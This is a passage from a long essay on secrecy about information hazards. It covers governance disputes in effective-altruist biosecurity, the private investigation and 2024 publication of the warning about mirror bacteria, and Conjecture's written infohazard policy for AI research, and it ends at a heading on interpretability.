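Other people in effective altruism had made this complaint more sharply. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish wrote that someone could end a discussion by calling "Info hazard!" without giving reasons, since the reasons might be hazards too. In *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Nadia Montazeri connected the problem to the funder, writing that Open Philanthropy was effectively the gatekeeper for all of the movement's efforts to bring people into biosecurity.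 She described its staff as unusually cautious even among experts, and too busy to explain their thinking to everyone who needed to learn it.

Montazeri wanted people to understand the caution they were practicing, not to be less cautious. Senior people disagreed about what counted as a hazard, and junior people could not easily learn from them because explaining why something was dangerous might spread the hazard, so the junior people deferred. A researcher who commented on her draft described a "gospel" of approved projects. People kept asking whether the researcher would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if those were the only choices.

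The comments under Montazeri's post contain a small example of deference. She had said the guidance did not represent a consensus among senior people. This surprised one reader, since Bakerlee held a senior post at Open Philanthropy and Alexanian had run every biosecurity information session the reader had attended. Alexanian replied that it was flattering but confusing to be considered senior, because many of her colleagues had a decade or more of experience that she lacked. She also listed ways people she respected disagreed with the guidance. Some wanted explicit policies instead of polite interruptions, some thought the document encouraged too much secrecy, and others worried that it was itself an attention hazard.

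Another commenter admitted avoiding technologies with possible harmful uses, partly out of deference and partly because selective secrecy seemed difficult. The commenter worked on ultraviolet light instead, but suspected that the avoided work might have been more valuable. Choices like this may have kept the list of approved ideas short without anyone at Open Philanthropy rejecting the alternatives.

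Montazeri's other main concern was policy. A mentor told her that advocates could not fully disclose their reasons for the policies they recommended, which made outsiders suspicious. Her example was powered respirators. At $500 each, buying them for 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion. They last around five years, so the annual cost would be about $8 billion, excluding storage. A government asked to spend that much would want to know which pandemic could make ordinary masks inadequate, and the advocate might be unwilling to answer.

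One reader proposed giving officials the least hazardous argument that supports a policy. For example, natural pandemics are enough to justify stockpiling basic masks, and laboratory accidents may justify developing better ones. This would work for many policies, but less well when the scale of the request depends on the reason the advocate is withholding. Officials who later discover the real reason may also trust the advocate less.

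Montazeri's mentor also said that the secrecy was already causing a backlash against effective altruists in biosecurity. The evidence for this is thin. When a reader asked for examples, Alexanian offered several critical articles that she would call suspicion or criticism rather than backlash. One was by Filippa Lentzos, who had also written about horsepox. The reader agreed with Lentzos that the attacks Open Philanthropy worried about were extremely unlikely in the near term, but thought Open Philanthropy gave more weight to the longer term and to unlikely events that would do enormous harm. If so, the dispute was about priorities and might have had little to do with withheld details.

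The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, another funder, thanked Montazeri for writing candidly about influential funders but thought information hazards were only one cause of the field's opacity. The grantmaker thought their own organization could share more if it overcame ordinary obstacles, namely the time it took to write things up, the effect openness might have on relationships with prospective donors, and public relations concerns. They thought these problems were easier to solve than the hazards, and that the field could discuss safer subjects more openly, such as how to maintain the international norm against biological weapons.

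As with MIRI's unpublished budgets, outsiders could not tell how much information was withheld for safety. A funder could help by stating which of its reasons for withholding applies, since a reason such as "we have not had time to write this up" would not help anyone plan an attack.

Montazeri disclosed that an Open Philanthropy scholarship paid for her research, and she thanked Alexanian, among others, for encouraging her to post. At least one grantee could therefore criticize the funder in public, though her post cannot show how many others decided not to. She suggested clearer manuals, a hotline for questions about hazards and a private online forum, and she is thanked in the May 2024 guidance for her feedback.

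### Eleven anonymous experts

Anonymity removes some of the pressure on people who depend on a funder. 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for *Anonymous answers* and published 11 of their responses on information hazards. It chose people it considered trustworthy and established in the field, all at least mid-career. They included government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, and only some identified with effective altruism.

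Expert 7 made the most serious charge, that a few people had used concerns about hazards to gain a great deal of power and influence in biosecurity. Expert 7 liked most of them but thought that, where their work was open enough to evaluate, they made too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. Expert 7 suspected that their secret threat models, their accounts of who might cause a catastrophe and how, also contained severe errors, which nobody outside could find. Expert 7 was usually unimpressed by the secrets people did share, and thought the status hierarchies resulting from secrecy were demoralizing, especially for junior staff.

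This resembles Kantrowitz's remark that insiders acquire an interest in secrecy because it brings them status. Even if everyone is honest, senior people will accumulate influence they would prefer to share if newcomers must consult them and they cannot give their reasons.

Several others wanted more openness. Expert 3 had found it hard even to learn what problem the field was trying to solve, and doubted that a few people from similar backgrounds would solve it in private. Expert 9 had publicized the horsepox synthesis because the threat was getting too little attention and governments could do something about it. Expert 5 complained that the American government withholds some dangerous DNA sequences from the people who screen synthetic DNA orders, so they may not recognize an order they should stop.

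Expert 5 also thought that "science fiction stories" about killing a billion people from a garage were more likely to inspire an attacker than an honest account of the cost, the delays and the chance of getting caught. Zawahiri's letter supports this argument, since he was responding to claims that the weapons were simple. An honest account still has to be vague in places, because an attacker could use a detailed list of obstacles to decide what to work on.

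Expert 11 argued for limited disclosure. In the early 1940s, the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was a closely guarded secret, and Expert 11 observed that in biology, too, the most dangerous information may be the mere acknowledgment that some harm is possible. Expert 11 tries to tell only the policymakers or specialists who need to know about threats, and is careful even with broad categories of threat. Expert 11 thinks the field needs more experts but should never become a mass movement. Expert 8 was irritated both by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it, and by being unable to discuss important issues.

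Most of the 11 experts held views between those of Experts 7 and 11. Expert 6 adjusts the level of detail to the audience, and Expert 10 considers whether the listener can act on the information and keep it private. Expert 2, who works in government, pointed out that contractors have rules for classifying a vulnerability they discover, while academics may have no obvious person to tell.

The interviews show that established people disagree and that some of them find the present secrecy harmful, but not how common either opinion is. 80,000 Hours selected the 11 experts, and even a random sample of that size would be too small to measure opinion in the field. Readers cannot tell whether Expert 7 had lost a dispute with the people being criticized, or whether Expert 11 helps decide what others may know. None of the 11 identifies a specific mistake that secrecy preserved or an attack that it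 prevented. Expert 7 was unable to see the hidden threat models, and so could not have identified either one in their case.

### Why computer security is more open

In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, Kaufman (2023), a software engineer who had moved to biosecurity, tried to explain why people who made that move might find their new field strange or even "rotten". Computer security researchers look for ways to break into systems. When they discover a flaw, they usually tell the company responsible, give it perhaps 90 days to fix the problem, and then publish the details. The company can repair its product, users can protect themselves fairly easily, and other programmers learn to avoid the same mistake.

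No company is responsible for fixing weaknesses in the human body, and Kaufman wrote that fixing a specific one can take years, that a complete fix may be impossible, and that protecting people in the meantime could be extremely expensive. He asked readers to imagine a world where computer security had never developed as a field, and where driverless cars and robot surgeons ran on badly protected software whose developers had moved on. Teaching everyone to find flaws in those machines would cause a disaster before anyone could repair them. Kaufman called the difference in openness between the two fields sad, because open discussion would be faster and would make it easier to choose priorities, but he thought the level of caution in biosecurity was about right.

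His argument explains more than a general preference for secrecy would. Under the 90-day rule, researchers disclose a flaw privately before publishing it, which works because the defense is quick, effective and often ready before attackers learn of the flaw. The same approach should work better in the parts of biology where someone can fix the problem as a software company would. Journalists showed in 2006 that they could order fragments of a viral genome from a company, and Bakerlee and Alexanian think publishing this was probably beneficial. They are also fairly relaxed about tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, partly because developers can change the models in response.

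By the same reasoning, a researcher who found a DNA company that failed to check its orders could warn the company, then name it publicly some months later if it did nothing. Bakerlee and Alexanian treat a list of such companies as a hazard, and it would show an attacker which companies to order from. But a company that never expects publicity has less reason to improve. Whether naming it is worthwhile depends on how quickly it would respond, which a researcher could find out by asking.

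### From advice to procedure

Some institutions have since tried to replace informal advice with explicit procedures. RAND, an American research organization, published *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) because it thought institutions lacked clear guidance on judging potentially hazardous findings. Other funders are also adopting reviews, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) wrote guidance on assessing biological research proposals for those that want to meet the safety commitments of the International Bio Funders' Compact. NTI advises funders to judge proposals on scientific merit first, then assess the shortlisted ones for the risk of accidents and deliberate misuse, including misuse of the information they would produce.

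A written review has an advantage over a conversation with a senior colleague because an applicant can learn what the reviewer was supposed to consider and object if the reviewer ignored it. But a funder can reject hazardous work without fully explaining why, and the applicant may never learn whether the main reason was the hazard or the quality of the proposal.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still favors defenses that work against many threats. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) highlights air filters, disinfectant vapors and stockpiles of protective equipment, and says the biosecurity team expects to direct more than $100 million that year. But it also invites proposals for informing policymakers, scientists and the public about a specific threat that does not yet exist, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules.

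## Mirror bacteria: from private investigation to publication

Open Philanthropy discouraged most research into specific new ways to cause a biological catastrophe, but its own staff and grantees spent several years privately investigating one such threat, mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger in the journal *Science*. They also released a 299-page technical report, in which they explained why they had decided to publish.

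Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. It could function normally, but immune systems would have trouble recognizing it, because they identify invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror molecules would fit the body's sensors poorly. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, the manuscript of the *Science* article, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread through many ecosystems and caused deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

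### Two separate conversations

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Northern Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an article for *MIT Technology Review*, describes the meeting and what followed. The group was enthusiastic about making mirror bacteria. The project would be extremely difficult, might reveal something about the origin of life, and could lead to a way of manufacturing mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly.

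The NSF funded early work on the biologists' recommendation. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism* (2026), puts the grants at around $4 million. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes the funding's stated aim, which was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells." Chinese and German government funders also supported mirror biology.

John Glass, who leads research on synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, attended the workshop. He told Ornes that no immunologists or infectious-disease specialists were there. Chemists and synthetic biologists also knew little about each other's progress, so hardly anyone could see both how feasible a mirror bacterium was becoming and what it might do to a living body.

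Open Philanthropy had been compiling research files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding work on biosecurity by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, the biologist who had criticized the publicity about horsepox. Esvelt read about immunology and about how microbes grow and compete, and became increasingly worried. In February 2022, Ornes reports, Esvelt described the problem over dinner near Washington to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had co-written the 2017 paper on managing dangerous results in the life sciences. Esvelt hoped Relman would find a mistake, but Relman was troubled too.

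### Asking experts to find the flaw

Relman took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well. He hoped one of them had already considered it and could explain why it was wrong, but some part of it was new to each of them. He then worked with the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jack Szostak and a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the NSF money for mirror cells. In late 2023 and early 2024 the effort became more systematic, and experts were asked to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

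Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering that immune cells must detect an invader and take hold of it before the body makes antibodies, and that they do both with chiral molecules. James Smith, who helped coordinate the scientists' working group, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the later antibody response depends on this early detection. A failure at that stage could therefore disable defenses that would otherwise work.

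Glass heard the argument in early 2024, when Relman and James Wagstaff of Open Philanthropy visited him. He told Ornes that he felt ill when he realized where his twenty years of work might lead.

This was a better test than asking a few trusted colleagues, because each specialist could check the part of the argument they understood best. An ecologist and an immunologist are also less likely to make the same mistake than two members of one institute. But the experts all heard the argument from people who were already worried, and those who found it convincing were the most likely to join the group, so the 38 signatures are not independent confirmations. Ornes mentions nobody who studied the argument in private and rejected it. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps the unconvinced went back to their own research.

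Relman has said that the early participants kept their conversations quiet because they did not want to be unduly alarmist or sound like crackpots. These are sensible reasons, but they have little to do with keeping information from attackers.

In the second half of 2024 the group wrote its report and began informing governments. Relman briefed officials at the White House, members of the defense community and the National Security Agency. Other members spoke to the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments, Brazilian research funders and, indirectly, the Chinese government. Glass said they were trying not to "blindside anybody". A few weeks before publication he told the security committee of an American synthetic biology consortium, whose members had to keep the news to themselves until the article appeared. The manuscript in the NSF's public repository still has "Confidential: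 Not for Further Circulation" at the top of every page.

Because the group consulted people in stages, it could have dropped the matter quietly if an early reviewer had found a fatal error, and it could correct smaller mistakes before governments or journalists heard about them. Each stage added people who could leak the argument, but the argument apparently stayed out of the news until the planned publication date, 12 December.

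### Why the group published

The working group wrote in the technical report that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it. It gave two reasons for drawing attention to this one.

One reason was that well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria if nobody raised serious concerns. Many academics had long hoped to do so, and public funders were helping them. In 2023, chemists reviewing mirror-image proteins in *Nature Reviews Chemistry* called mirror life "one of the ultimate applications" of their field. A scientist unaware of the danger might also make the bacteria hardier so that they were easier to grow in the laboratory. Private warnings could reach the few laboratories closest to the goal, but the group thought the wider field could avoid the danger only if many people knew about it.

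The group's other reason was that the technical barriers were still high. It estimated that making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. A terrorist who read the report would learn very little that was usable in the near future, while funders and scientists would learn how to avoid accidentally helping to create mirror bacteria. If they also avoided developing a few critical components, the barriers would stay high for everyone else. The group wanted this discussion to start before further advances lowered the barriers.

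The main defense against mirror bacteria is for scientists not to develop certain tools, and they can choose not to only if they hear about the danger in time. Once the tools exist, a warning can still discourage people from using them, but it can no longer keep the tools from someone who wants to cause harm. This is a stronger case for early disclosure than the usual argument that defenders need to know, which fails if they would build the same defense whenever the threat became public.

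The argument depends on how long the barriers will last. *Mirror life* (National Academies, 2025), the scientists' presentation, estimated that mirror bacteria were 15 to 30 years away by default, and more than 10 years away even with $500 million to $1 billion of dedicated funding. *Science Focus* reported in 2025 that biologists had not yet assembled even an ordinary living cell from scratch. But George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38 authors, told *Harvard Magazine* that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start with what scientists had published. Smith says Church thinks mirror life might be possible within a couple of years, and that most other estimates do not properly account for AI speeding up the research.

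If Church is right, the disclosure helped attackers more than the group expected, but it was also more urgent. Scientists would have had less time to stop developing the dangerous tools, and an attacker could already have found much of the relevant research in journals. Publishing looks worst if scientists ignore the warning and the barriers fall in about fifteen years, because an attacker could then have both the analysis and the means to use it.

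### What privacy protected, and what it cost

The basic idea was never secret. In 1992, after a team reported making the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out in a short letter to *Science* that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. In 2010, *Wired* published "Mirror-Image Cells Could Transform Science — or Kill Us All". Anyone looking for catastrophic possibilities could have found either publication. Relman told Ornes that twenty years ago the argument was almost entirely theoretical and synthetic biologists did not seriously consider it.

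The idea that mirror bacteria could be dangerous had been in print for three decades, so secrecy could not remove the idea hazard. It could still limit the attention hazard, because a warning from two Nobel laureates and 36 colleagues is more noticeable than a forgotten letter. It also withheld a detailed analysis that made the danger much more credible. These were good reasons for secrecy while the group did not know how hard it would be to make a mirror bacterium. Once the group was confident that the barriers were high, it had less reason to delay publication.

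Thirty-four months passed between Esvelt's dinner with Relman and publication, and research on mirror biology continued throughout. In 2022 Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, and a colleague reported in *Science* an advance in making large mirror-image molecules. Adamala still had her grant, but her group had made little progress toward a mirror cell, partly because of the pandemic, and she later chose not to renew the funding. The delay therefore probably did little direct harm, but that was partly luck, because nobody could have known in 2022 how slowly the work would go.

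The people keeping quiet could have reduced this risk without telling the public. Glass and Adamala already knew far more than Esvelt about building cells, so a private warning in 2022 would have given them no dangerous technical knowledge. It might have led them to change their plans sooner, and they could have corrected Esvelt's mistaken assumptions about feasibility. The strongest reason for waiting is that Esvelt was not an expert in most of the relevant fields and might have been wrong. A researcher might reasonably want an immunologist's opinion before telling colleagues that their work could end the world, but Glass heard about the danger roughly two years after Relman did.

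The private period gave the group time to build a convincing case. Public warnings in 1992 and 2010 had almost no effect, but the 2024 article persuaded funders to change their policies. A long technical analysis supported it, and its authors included scientists who had wanted to make mirror life themselves. Adamala and colleagues write that most of them were skeptical at first. An open investigation might have attracted critics earlier and reached the same conclusion faster, but it would have drawn attention to the danger before anyone had properly assessed the barriers.

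### The reaction

*The New York Times* covered the warning on the day of publication. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, who had heard Glass's confidential briefing, expected a public outcry and was shocked when there was none. In October 2025 Zadeh attended a panel on mirror life at a synthetic biology event in Paris. When the chair polled the audience, most said they had heard the term only briefly or not at all, and about a third had read about it extensively. Publicity therefore seems to have drawn less attention to the danger than one might have feared. But the group had published partly to warn synthetic biologists, and many of those interested enough to attend the panel still knew little about mirror life.

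Some of the 38 co-authors had mixed feelings about the publicity. Stanford (2024) quoted one who worried that the report could add to fear of biotechnology but thought it better to discuss such fears openly. Others welcomed publication because biosecurity researchers finally had a detailed worst case they could discuss in public.

Publication also allowed critics to challenge the argument. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". He later told Zadeh that they could not eat much of the food available to natural organisms and would face fierce competition from those organisms. The scientists who gave the warning had considered this, and reply that some nutrients have no handedness and are common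 enough, in bodies and in the environment, to support growth. They expect mirror bacteria to multiply somewhat more slowly than ordinary bacteria but to die much less often, because few predators or viruses could kill them.

A made-up example shows why both rates matter. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a patch of soil gain 10 percent a day through reproduction and lose about as many to predators and viruses, so their numbers stay level. A mirror strain that gains only 4 percent a day and loses 1 percent will double in about 24 days. If competition for food cuts its gains below 1 percent, it will die out. Ellington thinks the gains would be very low, while the group emphasizes the low losses. Nobody can measure either rate because mirror bacteria do not exist.

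Other critics question the immunological argument. Ornes reports that they point to sugars called glycans, which exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and which immune systems can recognize in either form. This shows that reversing a molecule does not always hide it, but not that enough of the immune system would work against an organism in which everything is reversed. Smith points out that losing a single important part of the immune system can be deadly. About 30 percent of patients with a rare disorder that impairs the receptors for detecting bacteria die before the age of two. The comparison is imperfect because the bacteria that kill these patients are often well adapted to living in people, and a mirror bacterium would not be.

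The authors disagree about how likely the worst case is. Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah and one of the 38, has said that a mirror organism would most likely starve, but that it might also consume the Earth's resources and compete with all existing life. The law professor Hank Greely, quoted in Stanford FSI's *Health Policy Forum*, is not convinced that mirror life would end all life on Earth but supports a moratorium on creating it. A moratorium is reasonable because the known benefits of mirror bacteria are small. Chemists can already make useful mirror-image molecules without them, so even a modest chance of a global catastrophe is enough reason not to build one.

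The most important objections concern what else a ban might prevent. Ellington told Zadeh that scientists were discussing the danger 25 years in advance and might block discoveries nobody can foresee. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, thinks that mirror life distracts from real biological threats and risks making biosecurity experts look as if they are raising false alarms. Even if mirror bacteria should not be made, both objections still apply if restrictions spread to harmless research or take money from more urgent problems.

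### Where to draw the line

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life. UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other major charities have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for clear limits on research well before such an organism becomes feasible.

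There is much less agreement about the steps toward a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues recommended stopping short of a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They proposed no new limits on making mirror-image molecules for other purposes. Adamala and Glass have since argued for stopping earlier, at the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and Adamala thinks that once scientists had a mirror version, the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward.

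Zhu has spent a decade working toward a mirror ribosome because it might make mirror-image drugs more efficiently than chemists can. He says his laboratory is years away from making one and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. He also objects to treating mirror-image molecules and mirror life as the same subject, and in *Nature* in September 2025 he warned against letting anxiety obscure what scientists do not know. Kay, who develops mirror-image drugs, is also interested in the ribosome, but he is undecided about whether having one would make it too easy for others to create mirror life.

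Both sides have a good point. Stopping at the ribosome would give up a possible medical tool because someone else might misuse it, but if work stopped only at the final assembly, almost everything an attacker needed would already exist. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since if even one laboratory decides the ribosome is safe and builds it, the rest of the work becomes easier for everyone. Private consultation could not have settled this dispute, because a limit works only if Zhu and the drug developers accept it.

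Filippa Lentzos, who had called for collective decisions after the horsepox experiment, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth". She wants funders and academic publishers to enforce it, because scientists depend on both, but admits that this would stop only legitimate research. She recalls that many papers appeared as soon as the United States ended its pause on certain virus experiments in 2017, as if the work had continued throughout. Many of the scientists Zadeh interviewed expected to discuss possible limits at a conference in Singapore in September 2026.

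### Getting evidence without making the organism

The group recommended against creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The most direct way to get such evidence would be to make one and test it, which the recommendation forbids. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, observes that policymakers need better evidence to justify restrictions, but that research to provide it could bring the threat closer. A summary on the Longterm Wiki says that the think tank proposed a way to separate safe research from dangerous research, and listed gaps in knowledge that scientists could safely fill.

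Scientists can learn much from separate molecules, which cannot reproduce. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror-image proteins resisted being cut up by immune cells, as proteins normally are, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. They suggest more studies of how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, and some of their critics want the same experiments. If immune cells responded strongly to many kinds of mirror molecule, the case for alarm would be weaker. But these studies can only narrow the uncertainty, because a weak response to a single molecule cannot show how a body would respond to a whole bacterium that was growing and damaging tissue.

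Adamala and colleagues want research on countermeasures to be open and international, so that other countries trust its purpose. Openness would also let outsiders check the experiments, which matters because the same few funders have paid for much of the investigation. Open Philanthropy funded Esvelt, Smith and others for work on the article or the technical report, and supplied staff to the working group. Wagstaff left Open Philanthropy in 2024 to set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that assesses the risk. Smith now directs the nonprofit, which also has money from Sloan and other donors. Wagstaff returned to the funder in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *James Wagstaff*.

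The article's acknowledgements disclose most of these connections. The Venter Institute's page *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and the staff involved received no funding related to the research. It lists Smith and Sebastian Oehm among those staff, although the acknowledgements mention funding for both. The money may not have passed through the institute, but the page does not explain the discrepancy. None of this makes the immunology wrong, and immunologists with no connection to the funders can now check it.

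The group also recommended research on detecting mirror bacteria. This research would be useful however dangerous the bacteria turn out to be, and it does not require making any. Nield (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life.

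## Conjecture's written secrecy policy and the dispute over publishing alignment research

A company doing AI research has to make many small decisions about publication, often about ideas whose importance nobody knows yet, whereas the scientists who investigated mirror bacteria had to make one large one. The London company Conjecture tried to write a routine for these small decisions. It released Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) in July of that year so that others could hold it to account, and it hoped that other organizations would adopt something similar.

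In 2020, Connor Leahy, now Conjecture's chief executive, co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built language models like OpenAI's and gave them away. But he and his co-founders started Conjecture with a rule of nondisclosure by default, like the one MIRI had adopted in 2018. Leahy said the rule gave the company time to think before releasing anything. He also thought alignment researchers would almost certainly come across ways to make AI more powerful, because one of the main limits on the usefulness of existing models was that they did not do what people wanted.

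### One project under the policy

The policy covered only information that could speed up progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Conjecture explicitly excluded information that was merely embarrassing. Three of the policy's five examples of likely hazards were code, techniques and theories that would help train AI systems faster. The other two were attention hazards, in which outsiders would learn that Conjecture had used a published technique for faster training or was interested in one.

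Conjecture's policy classified every project as secret, private or public. Staff could discuss a secret project only with named individuals and a private one only with named groups, such as the staff of another alignment organization. Conjecture restricted secrets even among its own employees, reasoning that if each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21 percent. For five people, the chance is 77 percent.

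Suppose Ana, a researcher on a public project, notices that large parts of an AI system do nothing during training. Skipping them might make training cheaper, so she has to treat the idea as hazardous until she has checked with her project's leader or the "infohazard coordinator", who has access to every secret and private project. Conjecture's coordinator was Leahy.

Ana asks Leahy to open a secret project. He accepts by default and has to justify any refusal. They discuss what the project covers, what already exists in writing, and who knows about it. They create an access document that lists everyone who knows the secret: Ana, three colleagues and Leahy. Ana moves her notes to a folder that only these five can open, and they now talk about the project in person where possible. They can agree in writing that certain facts are safe to share more widely, but everything else about the project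 stays secret.

If somebody at a conference asks Ana about her work, she may say only that she is working on something secret. Taylor wished MIRI had used this rule. Conjecture advised staff to steer such conversations toward public projects but to admit, if asked directly, that they were following a secrecy policy. If another researcher mentions an idea very close to hers, Ana can listen but cannot offer anything in return.

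Ana would like help from Carla, a statistician at another institute. She first consults the project's leader and then tells the other members, who can object. If anyone does, Leahy decides. He can also veto Carla when nobody objects, but is supposed to only if he knows something about her that the others do not.

Months later the savings turn out to be small, and Ana wants to publish. All the members and Leahy must agree before the project can become private. To make it public, every member must agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders, and mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as possibilities.

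The outside reviewers were a good idea because they could correct a mistake that everyone at Conjecture shared, and requiring a majority prevented one nervous reviewer from blocking a harmless paper. But any project member could still block it, and such vetoes bias a group toward silence. One reader of the policy noticed that this made a secret harder to release as more people learned it, even though it was also more likely to have leaked by then.

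Staff signed nondisclosure agreements, and Conjecture promised to dismiss anyone who leaked a secret intentionally. Leahy would judge whether a leak was intentional, unless he was the suspect, in which case his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide. Between organizations, the main sanction was damage to the leaker's reputation. Conjecture thought this was enough because the field was so small that a person known for leaking secrets would find it hard to work with anyone. But the risk to reputation deters only leaks that people can trace. If a rival started skipping idle parts of its own systems, Ana could not easily tell whether Carla had talked or the rival had come up with the same idea independently.

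Conjecture was unusually candid in the policy about the strain of keeping secrets. Most employees were young immigrants who socialized largely with coworkers and mostly talked about work. The company considered never assigning anyone only to secret projects, and two staff members volunteered as confidants. It also insisted that access to a secret was not a sign of status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. This addresses Kantrowitz's worry about status, though a written policy cannot by itself remove the prestige of having access.

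### What should be secret?

A reader on LessWrong, where Conjecture had posted the policy, called it more of a process document than the kind of policy they were looking for. Apart from its five examples, the policy gave little help in deciding whether and why a particular idea was dangerous.

This is a fair criticism. The main instruction was to make a project secret if it "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", which is almost as broad as the presumption behind MIRI's policy. Elsewhere, Conjecture advised that employees could freely discuss an idea useful for alignment if they saw only a very small chance that it would help capabilities. Ana could use these passages to justify either secrecy or openness, since neither specifies how small the chance must be.

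Conjecture intended to write better guidelines after a few months of practice. A shorter version of the policy on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), omits this plan and the names of the possible outside reviewers. Both versions call for quarterly reviews of the rules and each project's access list, but neither requires anyone to ask whether an old secret still needs protection. Conjecture also made no promise of eventual publication like Breit's in 1940, so its secrets could last indefinitely unless somebody proposed releasing them.

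A clear procedure is useful even without a good test for which information is dangerous. Under Conjecture's policy, employees knew whom to ask and other organizations knew what would happen to information they shared, while Kwa's team at MIRI had no such clarity.

### What became of the policy

In *Conjecture*, a retrospective published in November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues reported that the policy bound all employees. Many people had praised it, but no other organization had publicly committed to anything similar, and they knew of only one that had done so privately. AI developers kept releasing more powerful models at the same pace.

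In the retrospective, Conjecture also admitted that most of its research had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem." It said it had spent too long polishing its work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. Because it wanted criticism, it resolved to publish faster, except where there were information hazards, and to accept that some of this work would be wrong or even stupid. Ben Pace, who had advised Conjecture to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them, commented that he was glad it had done so and that it could do more.

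Conjecture then shifted to cognitive emulation, a project to build AI systems that reason in limited, humanlike steps that people can follow. It withheld details under the policy, and in 2023 two anonymous critics complained that this made the plan hard to evaluate. They suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers outside the company. They also worried that only Leahy could see all of Conjecture's work, so employees might not know enough to judge whether the company was making AI more dangerous. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, but called the critique a "hit piece" and said it had already discussed its strategy with a group of grantmakers more openly than almost any other organization in the field.

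In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour publicly explained the thinking behind their approach in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They compared AI to a badly written database that its owner can change only by running millions of tests, and argued that engineers should instead build AI as software they understand. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI.

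Conjecture does not appear to have released the projects it classified as secret, and outsiders do not know how many there were or whether any were valuable. The policy named successors to Leahy as coordinator but had no instructions for what to do if the company shut down. If Ana's idea was still secret in 2026, the people on her access list might have wondered who could now give permission to publish it.

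### The case for needing a reason to publish

Some evidence supports Conjecture's premise that alignment findings often help capabilities. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT. The method made language models more helpful and less offensive, but also far more attractive as products, which brought more money into the race to build powerful AI.

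Some people therefore want researchers to ask whether a result helps alignment *more* than it helps capabilities. Suppose alignment researchers need ten more years to solve their problem, and developers need eight to build an AI system powerful enough to make that problem urgent. A result that saves alignment researchers six months and developers one month narrows the gap from 24 months to 19, but one that saves each group three months leaves it unchanged.

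One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that almost all ideas about AI fail this test, because developers have more people and money, and because a method for making AI understandable or obedient is useful to anyone, including a company that ignores the danger. The writer wanted researchers to share ideas only with trusted colleagues, and suggested that those who found this too hard should work on something else. The writer conceded that no infrastructure for private sharing existed.

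The test is sensible, but applying it this way assumes that alignment researchers already know which of their ideas are good. Conjecture spent months on work that it later judged to have made little progress. Publishing a mistaken idea is unlikely to help developers much, and criticism can save researchers time by steering them away from it. The argument for silence is strongest when a technique clearly works and a developer could use it immediately.

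### Interpretability

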